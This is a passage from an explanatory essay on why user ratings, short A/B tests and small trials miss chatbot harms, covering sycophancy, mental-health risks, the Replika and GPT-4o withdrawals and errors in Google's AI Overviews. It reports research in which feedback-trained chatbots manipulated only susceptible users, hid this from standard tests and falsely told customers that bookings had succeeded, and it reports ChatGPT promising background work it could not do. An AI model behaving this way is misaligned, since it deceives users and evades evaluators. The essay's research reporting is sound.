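Users' thumbs-up ratings don't necessarily shape a model's behaviour directly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers for use in training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model therefore favoured such answers less than users' ratings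 would suggest, but it didn't filter them out either.

### A model that flatters only some users

Training on ratings can also produce a model that treats susceptible users differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. In one experiment, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. After training, the chatbot used cues in what users had revealed about themselves to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the 2% while giving the others sound advice.

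If the only aim is approval, the best possible policy is to tell each user what they like to hear. Harmful behaviour learned this way is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, a model trained for approval scored the same as it had before the training, because the test prompts didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent such results by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired with a chatbot that booked flights. When trained without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell customers that failed bookings had gone through. The filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot instead learned to talk customers out of booking.

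The researchers set the 2% figure in their simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. Real feedback is also much sparser. If only one message in a thousand gets a heart, a company may not collect enough feedback from a small group of users for a model to learn to single them out.

### Looking for harm where users become unhappy

Users' reactions can also help a company find harm if it uses them to decide which conversations to examine. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. OpenAI uses AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

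One user lost all the data in a spreadsheet after ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without checking what the user meant. Another waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight responses in a row with the same offer to continue, each harmless by itself, until the user told it to stop. A company testing such offers could learn more from that conversation than from a small change in its average rating.

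Even if violations are twice as common in conversations that turn sour, most of them can still occur in other conversations. Suppose 5% of conversations turn sour, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 conversations, the 500 sour ones would contain 10 violations and the other 9,500 would contain 95. Reviewers who read only the sour conversations would miss about 90% of the violations. Sheahan gives only the ratio, so the real proportions may be quite different.

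The search is also weakest when the harm feels pleasant to the user, because someone who is delighted that ChatGPT has confirmed a conspiracy won't show a worsening mood. It won't reliably find harm to other people either. It found a user whom ChatGPT was helping to beg someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, but only because the user's messages mentioned being in distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

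OpenAI says it doesn't use sentiment as a training target, and the method depends on that. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep people cheerful, fewer conversations would turn negative even when something had gone wrong, and the search would have fewer signs of problems to work from. The same thing had happened with thumbs-up ratings and HH.

### When a rating is worth trusting

Ratings are most useful for detecting faults that users can see and have no reason to enjoy, such as a deleted spreadsheet or code that doesn't run. Even these faults can be missed if a company asks for ratings too early. A customer might give the booking chatbot's false answer a thumbs-up and discover the truth only at the airport. A company can make ratings more reliable for such faults by asking again once people know how things turned out.

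A later survey won't help if the user never recognises the harm, or if someone else suffers it. The company then needs a standard that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased. Anthropic used a classifier to assess what Claude had said, and it found the conspiracy conversations despite their good ratings. Such classifiers make mistakes, but those mistakes don't necessarily favour responses that users enjoy. If a new version suddenly becomes more popular for advice about relationships or health, the company should read some of those conversations before it counts the rise as a success.

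## Why rare and slow harms escape a short test

A classifier that recognises harmful conversations is useful in a live test only if the test includes enough of them. The most serious harms are rare and some take months to develop, while an A/B test often lasts about a week.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% comes to 560,000 people, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. The figures count people in distress whatever the cause, so they don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change substantially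 as its methods improved.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose a company tests a new version of its chatbot that raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.084%, an increase of one fifth. With 800 million weekly users, that would mean about 112,000 more people a week. To detect the increase reliably, each group in the test needs n users:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

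Here p₀ is the share of users with these signs under the old version, and p₁ is the share under the new one. The two numbers at the start allow for chance, since even two identical versions would rarely produce exactly the same number of cases. With 1.96, a test of identical versions would falsely indicate a real difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real, at 80%. For 90% power, the company would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and need about a third more users.

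The part in square brackets measures how much the outcome varies from user to user. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two versions, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many users.

For a rise from 0.07% to 0.084%, n is about 616,000 per group. The group with the old version would have about 431 cases and the group with the new version about 517. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between the groups by about 31 cases. The expected gap of 86 cases is 2.8 times as large, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

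The same formula shows how much easier it is to detect a change in something common:

| What changes | Old version | New version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up ratings | 70% | 72% | 8,100 |
| Cases double | 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Cases rise by a fifth | 0.07% | 0.084% | 616,000 |
| Cases rise by a fifth, but the detector makes mistakes | 0.156% flagged | 0.167% flagged | 2.0 million |

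If each user leaves one rating, a test with 10,000 people in each group would probably show that users like the new version better. But each group would include only seven or eight people with signs of psychosis or mania, far too few to tell whether the new version was more dangerous. Even with 100,000 people in each group, the test would miss a 20% rise in such cases about four times out of five.

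These figures illustrate the method and do not estimate the effect of ChatGPT or any other product. The starting rate comes from OpenAI's estimate, and the increases are invented.

A company as large as OpenAI has enough users for such a test, since 1% of its 800 million users is 8 million people. A company with ten million users would need to put about 12% of them into the two groups. A company also has to count the cases, which OpenAI wasn't doing when it tested the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

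### When the detector makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the company recognises every case. OpenAI acknowledges that its system can't, and that it must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

Suppose the detector finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. Among 100,000 users of the old version, 70 have signs of psychosis or mania. The detector finds 56 of them and wrongly flags about 100 other people. Among 100,000 users of the new version, 84 have these signs. The detector finds 67 of them and again wrongly flags about 100 others. The number of flagged users rises by only 7%, from 156 to 167, although the number of real cases rises by 20%. To detect the increase, the company now needs about 2.0 million users in each group.

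Testing more users won't help if the detector's mistakes depend on which version someone has. A new version that encouraged people to write more about their feelings would give the detector more text to flag, even if nobody was worse off. A version that changed the subject whenever someone sounded paranoid could reduce the number of flagged users without helping any of them.

OpenAI partly avoids the problem of rarity by testing its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. In more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, it judged that its October 2025 model behaved properly 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. A few dozen such conversations would be enough to reveal a gap that wide, but a replay of ordinary past conversations would include very few of them. These scores measure only what the model writes, so the company still has to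 find out how the responses affect users.

### When a test finds no cases at all

A company may find no case of a very serious event in a test, such as a user going to hospital after a delusional conversation. If each user has probability p of experiencing the event, the chance that none of n users does is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If no such event occurs in a test of 100,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 800 million users, that rate would mean 24,000 people.

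Even this limit holds only if the company would have learned of every event. Hospitals don't report admissions to chatbot makers, so a company that has heard of no cases can't assume there were none.

### What more users cannot fix

A test of 100 million people that ends after a week can't detect a harm that begins in the third month. If a company keeps some of its chatbot's users on the old version for months, it may catch such a harm. But if both versions slowly make people lonelier at the same rate, the two groups won't differ, and the company would need to compare its users with people who have stopped using the chatbot.

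A large test can also miss harm to a small group because it measures the average. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that constant validation is especially risky for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Suppose a new version lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by only 0.015 standard deviations, and the company needs about 70,000 people on each version to detect that. If it knew who the vulnerable users were, it could test them separately and would need only about 174 on each version.

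As with thumbs-up ratings, a small benefit to everyone else could hide harm to users prone to delusions, and a larger test would then only make the company more certain that the change was an improvement. Companies rarely know which users are prone to delusions, and many people would object if companies tried to find out. Searching through subgroups after the test creates false alarms. With 20 separate subgroups and no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is 64% at the usual 5% threshold.

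A harmful version can look better when the people it harms stop using it. Suppose 1% of users rate their wellbeing at 20 out of 100 and the rest rate it at 70. If the 1% quit, the average rises from 69.5 to 70, although nobody feels better. OpenAI's estimates have the same weakness as a measure of safety because they cover only people active in a given week. They leave out people who have become too ill to use ChatGPT or whose families have taken away their phones.

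The company never learns about many important outcomes. A chatbot's records contain what people type, but usually don't show whether they lost a job, stopped seeing friends or took their medicine. They contain even less about harm to people who don't use the product.

### Trials designed to find slow harm

Researchers can learn more about these outcomes by recruiting volunteers and asking about their lives outside the chatbot, as OpenAI and MIT did in their 2024 study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 981 people who completed the four-week trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

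OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that participants gave explicit consent and received $100. The researchers registered their questions in advance. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, none of which an ordinary A/B test measures.

Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people for each voice setting, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so smaller effects could easily have gone undetected. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned the amount of use, so they couldn't tell cause from effect. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have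 been better off without one.

At OpenAI's estimated rate, fewer than one of the 981 trial participants would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The trial was large enough to detect fairly common changes in loneliness or dependence, but far too small to detect the crises that were later reported in the news.

The study led the safety researchers to the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that nothing came of the idea for months. The criticism of the evidence on heavy use was reasonable, but OpenAI could have tested the idea directly by giving the reminders to a random half of its heaviest users and following both groups.

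The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran a larger trial with the University of Oxford in 2025. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. The researchers made them with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that participants couldn't easily override by asking for a different style. The 2,028 UK adults enrolled were to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half about personal and emotional subjects and half about British politics.

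In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A short A/B test would have exaggerated the lasting appeal of the warmer chatbot. Over the same month, people became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, and the sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

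Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to part from it, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional such person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional subjects. These are statistical classifications based on people's ratings, not medical diagnoses.

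The warmer versions neither improved nor worsened emotional health on average. The margin of error ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which is good evidence against a large average difference over a month. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a separate group who used the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones made no difference, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

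Participants used the trial's button for reporting harm only to report technical problems. By the rule of three, with no recorded harm among the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, about twice OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The sessions were also short, and the trial's model, Llama 3.1, was much smaller than the leading models of the time.

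*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. Some participants discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while others used no AI. The study by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, so a company that tracked only how much its users socialised would have missed the difference. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

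Researchers can also study slow effects by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. This would be expected if the effect builds up slowly, though long-standing users may differ in other ways.

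The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a result is more likely to reach significance if chance has inflated it, so the true effect may be smaller than the one they found. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the others. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers, but this can't fully recover what those people would have said.

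Some of the other trials that found no effect were too small to rule out one of this size. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

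Studies that follow people for longer have usually not assigned them to groups at random. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed more deeply involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. The survey can't show whether the chatbots displaced other people or whether people with fewer friends kept using the chatbots, and nearly two thirds of the original group didn't take the second survey.

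Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a comparison of Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika with posts by similar people. The Replika users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching people on their past posts makes the comparison fairer, but someone may turn to a companion app just as their life gets worse for reasons the posts don't mention.

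A randomised trial at the Oxford Internet Institute is meant to track how using chatbots changes people's views of one another over several months. A trial of that length could reveal slow changes in ordinary users. But researchers would need more than 1.2 million participants to detect a one-fifth rise in something as rare as psychosis, and they could hardly recruit that many without help from a company that already has them as customers.

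## When withdrawing a chatbot hurts its users: Replika and GPT-4o

A company that discovers a slow harm after several months can still withdraw the feature that causes it. But by then some people may rely on the feature, and losing it can hurt them too. This happened to Replika's users in 2023 and to ChatGPT's users in 2025 and again in 2026.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion whose appearance and personality they can customise. In early 2023 about half of its users treated the companion as a romantic partner, and subscribers could use it for erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The authority threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

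The authority had reason to worry. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about Replika, quotes someone who wrote that the chatbot kept sexualising them after they had said they were a minor. Luka, Replika's developer, strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, without warning. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

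A Harvard Business School team studied the reaction. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023:

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
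| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and in 40, about losing it altogether.

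The figures on mental health are weaker. The fivefold rise starts from only four posts, and total posts per day quadrupled. Upset users may have come to Reddit to complain, while contented users had no new reason to post. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data alone can't establish cause and effect.

Their explanation is that users felt they had lost their original companion, even though the app still worked. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. People whose imagined companion turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The option to go back to the old version reduced the score from 51 to 39. In another experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's understanding of language raised the mourning score slightly, from 14 to 21. These results suggest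 that an upgrade can also feel like a loss, though they measure how people expect to feel, which may differ from how they would feel.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. It presented the change as an upgrade, but most users lost access to GPT-4o and many protested. Within days, OpenAI restored the older model for paying users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

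*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in the campaign, so these percentages don't measure how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

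OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026, 15 days before it took effect. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used. It added that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI didn't say what total it was based on, but 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in autumn 2025 would be 800,000. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

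OpenAI gave no safety reason for retiring GPT-4o, although it had earlier said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in part by reducing "unhealthy" emotional reliance. Wu (2026) notes this in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and quotes an OpenAI employee who had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon".

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and the number per day peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. A language model sorted the posts, so the percentages are approximate.

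Replika's users seem to have taken their loss harder than GPT-4o's users did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a comparison of Reddit posts about Replika's removal of role-play and the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and wrote more often about losing their companion completely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health. The risk therefore depends partly on how people use a chatbot, regardless of what the company designed it for.

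### Harm or dependence?

The distress might mean that the withdrawals harmed people. It might also mean that people had become so dependent that the companies were right to act. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the protest a safety concern. Some Replika users were dependent long before 2023. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an analysis of 582 posts from 2017 to 2021 in which users felt that the chatbot had its own needs that they had to attend to.

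Distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show whether it was good for its users, because people grieve for a good friend and also suffer when they give up an addictive drug. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, people grew sadder about parting from warmer chatbots, even though those chatbots had not changed their emotional health on average. Withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt someone badly for a week and leave them better off a year later.

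Researchers could learn more by comparing people who lose a chatbot with similar people who keep it. OpenAI could have retired GPT-4o for a random half of its regular users in February and for the rest in August. It would have needed to survey both groups before February and for months afterwards, including people who left ChatGPT. If GPT-4o had been harming its users, the group that lost it first should have been less lonely by the summer than the group that still had it, and should have seen more of other people. If it had been supporting them, the first group should still have been worse off.

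The survey would also have to cover what people used instead of GPT-4o, since someone who moves to another flattering chatbot may be just as dependent. Averages could also be misleading, because losing GPT-4o might protect a few people prone to delusions while depriving many others of comfort.

In the closest existing experiment, Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. Two weeks after the break ended, those who had stopped for two weeks were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group, and their mood had not changed significantly. This suggests that ordinary users can do without a chatbot and may even benefit. But the participants mostly used AI for productivity, and they had volunteered knowing they would regain access. People who regarded GPT-4o as a partner would probably not have signed up.

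The evidence so far shows that the withdrawals caused distress, but not whether the people affected ended up better or worse off. Neither company justified its decision by saying that adults had become dependent. Luka was responding to a regulator's concern about children. It later restored role-play for existing users, which suggests it could have protected children without taking the feature away from every adult.

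### Notice, gradual transition and export

Even a justified withdrawal can do unnecessary damage if the company handles it badly. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases since 2023 in which a company changed, restricted or shut down an AI that people used for companionship. In 20 of them the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

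The researchers analysed more than seven million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of these changes, and used three other forums to account for wider shifts in mood. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% as soon as the change took effect. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 11%, though the margin of error includes no change.

Loneliness rose more where companies offered no practical help. The odds of a lonely post, relative to their earlier level, were 49% higher than in cases where companies had helped (margin of error 7% to 108%). The difference then shrank by nearly 4% a day, so on the central estimates it would have disappeared after about ten days. Help may therefore reduce the initial rise in loneliness more than it changes the long-term outcome. But the comparison covers 19 cases, and companies that help their users may handle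 other things better too. For most kinds of change, the sample also excludes cases in which no users complained.

Advance notice gives people time to save conversations, finish projects and prepare themselves. Lai quotes one user who wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Do and colleagues found no clear link between notice and users' immediate reaction, but language suggesting depression grew faster afterwards where companies had given too little notice. They also cite an experiment in which warning people before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it gave 30 days' notice of GPT-4.5's retirement and 90 days' notice of o3's.

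A gradual transition keeps the old version available for a while. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after individual users lost it. Those customers had workflows to rebuild, but some individuals had at least as much to lose. If the old version is dangerous, however, a long transition prolongs the danger. The company could then at least stop more people from becoming attached by closing the old version to new users first, as Luka did when it restored role-play only for people who had joined earlier.

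Exporting conversations helps people who want a record or hope to recreate a companion elsewhere. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export theirs when the company turned to business products. But an export can't preserve the way a model responds. One ChatGPT user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote on X, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Some campaigners therefore want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that they can run it themselves. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported on one such proposal in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). If OpenAI published the weights, it could never withdraw or repair the copies people had downloaded, even if it found a serious fault.

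A company can also help people accept that the relationship is over. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes endings that direct people towards human relationships, and reports that no major platform had deliberately designed one. Such an ending would help users whether the chatbot had been good or bad for them.

### Why later rollbacks become harder

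When OpenAI rolled back its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, people had been using it for only a few days. GPT-4o itself had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. Users can grow more attached during the months a company needs to detect a slow harm, so the company may find the harm only when withdrawal has become most painful for them.

Withdrawal also becomes more expensive. After the removal, many posts on Replika's forums mentioned refunds, and De Freitas and colleagues found that people with lifetime subscriptions felt closer to their companions than monthly subscribers did. The most attached users are probably among those who return most often and give the warmest ratings. If they leave, a rollback that makes people safer will look like a failure on the company's usual metrics.

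Bringing GPT-4o back within days also gave campaigners good reason to think that protest could work again. Altman's promise to give plenty of notice before withdrawing it again was fair to people who depended on the model, but it would be hard to keep if OpenAI discovered a danger that required immediate withdrawal. A company that makes such a promise should state in advance that it doesn't cover emergencies.

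The protests have continued with newer models. In November 2026, users objected when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that they considered its replacement inferior. A company could give a new personality to a small group for several months before releasing it to everyone, so that fewer people are disappointed if it may later have to withdraw it. It would also need to ask the group regularly how they would feel about losing the personality.

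## Google and Apple scale back AI summaries

A company can withdraw AI summaries of search results or news alerts more easily than an AI companion, because few people would grieve the loss of a summary. After outsiders published mistakes in their summaries, Google and Apple each removed the feature for some subjects or apps and kept it for the rest.

### Google's first AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a short answer that Google's Gemini model writes from web pages, shown above the ordinary search results. According to 9to5Google (2024), Google had run the feature for about a year as an experiment called the Search Generative Experience. In May 2024, Google launched it for everyone in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that hundreds of millions of people would have it by the following week.

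Users were soon sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google explained these answers on 30 May in a post titled *AI Overviews*. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discussed it, so the overview drew on satire that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Both overviews repeated their sources, so checking them only against those sources would not have caught the errors.

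Google wrote that it had tested the feature extensively, with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on a share of live searches. Typical queries leave out questions that hardly anyone asks. Google added that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". That is true, but fewer people would have seen the same mistakes if the launch had been slower.

The company also reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers overviews that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, but not ordinary factual errors such as a wrong date. It also counts each query once, however many people type it. Google said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page extracts it already showed above some results, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

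Google then narrowed the feature. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, used less satire and forum material, and stopped showing overviews for some queries where they weren't helping. It also tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* cites figures from BrightEdge, a search marketing company, in which the share of searches with an overview fell from 11% to under 7% during June 2024. But the share had started at about 15% and had been falling since April, before the launch, so the embarrassing answers can't explain the whole decline.

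### Health answers in 2026

In January 2026 the Guardian asked health experts to review Google's AI overviews on medical subjects. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and said it could make patients more likely to die. Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease might mistake their results for normal and delay seeing a doctor.

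Google removed the overviews for two queries, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Android Authority notes that Google removed them only for specific phrases, not for all health searches. Google also disputed the findings, saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", as Search Engine Journal reported. It told the technology site Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the information "not inaccurate" (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*). The clinicians and the Guardian's experts could both be right, since a range can be accurate for most people and still mislead a patient to whom it doesn't apply.

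Removing an answer for two phrases protects only people who search for those phrases. In 2024 Google said that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. It told Gizmodo that it makes broad improvements when overviews lack context, so it may have changed overviews for other searches too.

Even so, health overviews remained common. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote marking criteria for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. Overviews cited no source for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with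 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

The 22.2% covers only questions for which physicians had anticipated a particular bad answer, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all health overviews are harmful. Half of the test questions also had at least 31 words, far more than a search like "liver test normal range". A language model graded the answers, although it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another.

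Google has since faced pressure from courts and charities. A German court held the company liable for false AI Overview answers (Bonk, 2026). In November, Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK and other charities in asking the British government to set safety standards for AI health information and monitor its effect on patients.

### How a low error rate produces millions of errors

AI Overviews now have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Google's chief executive told investors in July that the company had combined them with AI Mode, its conversational search (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

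The overviews have become more accurate. The start-up Oumi tested them for the New York Times on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. It found 85% of the answers correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model (The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*).

To turn an error rate into a number of errors, one also needs to know how many overviews people see. Search Engine Land puts Google's volume at more than 5 trillion searches a year. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them, rising to 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. Together these figures give a rough estimate:

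- 5 trillion searches a year ÷ 365 ≈ 13.7 billion searches a day
- 13.7 billion × 13.7% ≈ 1.9 billion overviews a day
- 1.9 billion × 9% ≈ 170 million wrong overviews a day, or about 7 million an hour

Search Engine Land's own estimate is tens of millions of errors an hour, but that assumes every search produces an overview. Even 7 million may be too high. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and Google objects that the benchmark has errors of its own and doesn't resemble what people search for. Trending searches may not be typical either. But even if only 1% of overviews were wrong, there would be about 19 million errors a day. If the policy violations that Google counted in 2024 occurred in one of every 7 million overviews today, people would see about 270 of them a day.

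Oumi's estimate of the number of errors shows that Google can't judge the scale of the problem from the handful that become famous. It doesn't show whether the feature leaves people worse informed, because ordinary web pages contain mistakes too, and Oumi didn't test what users would have believed if they had read the normal results instead.
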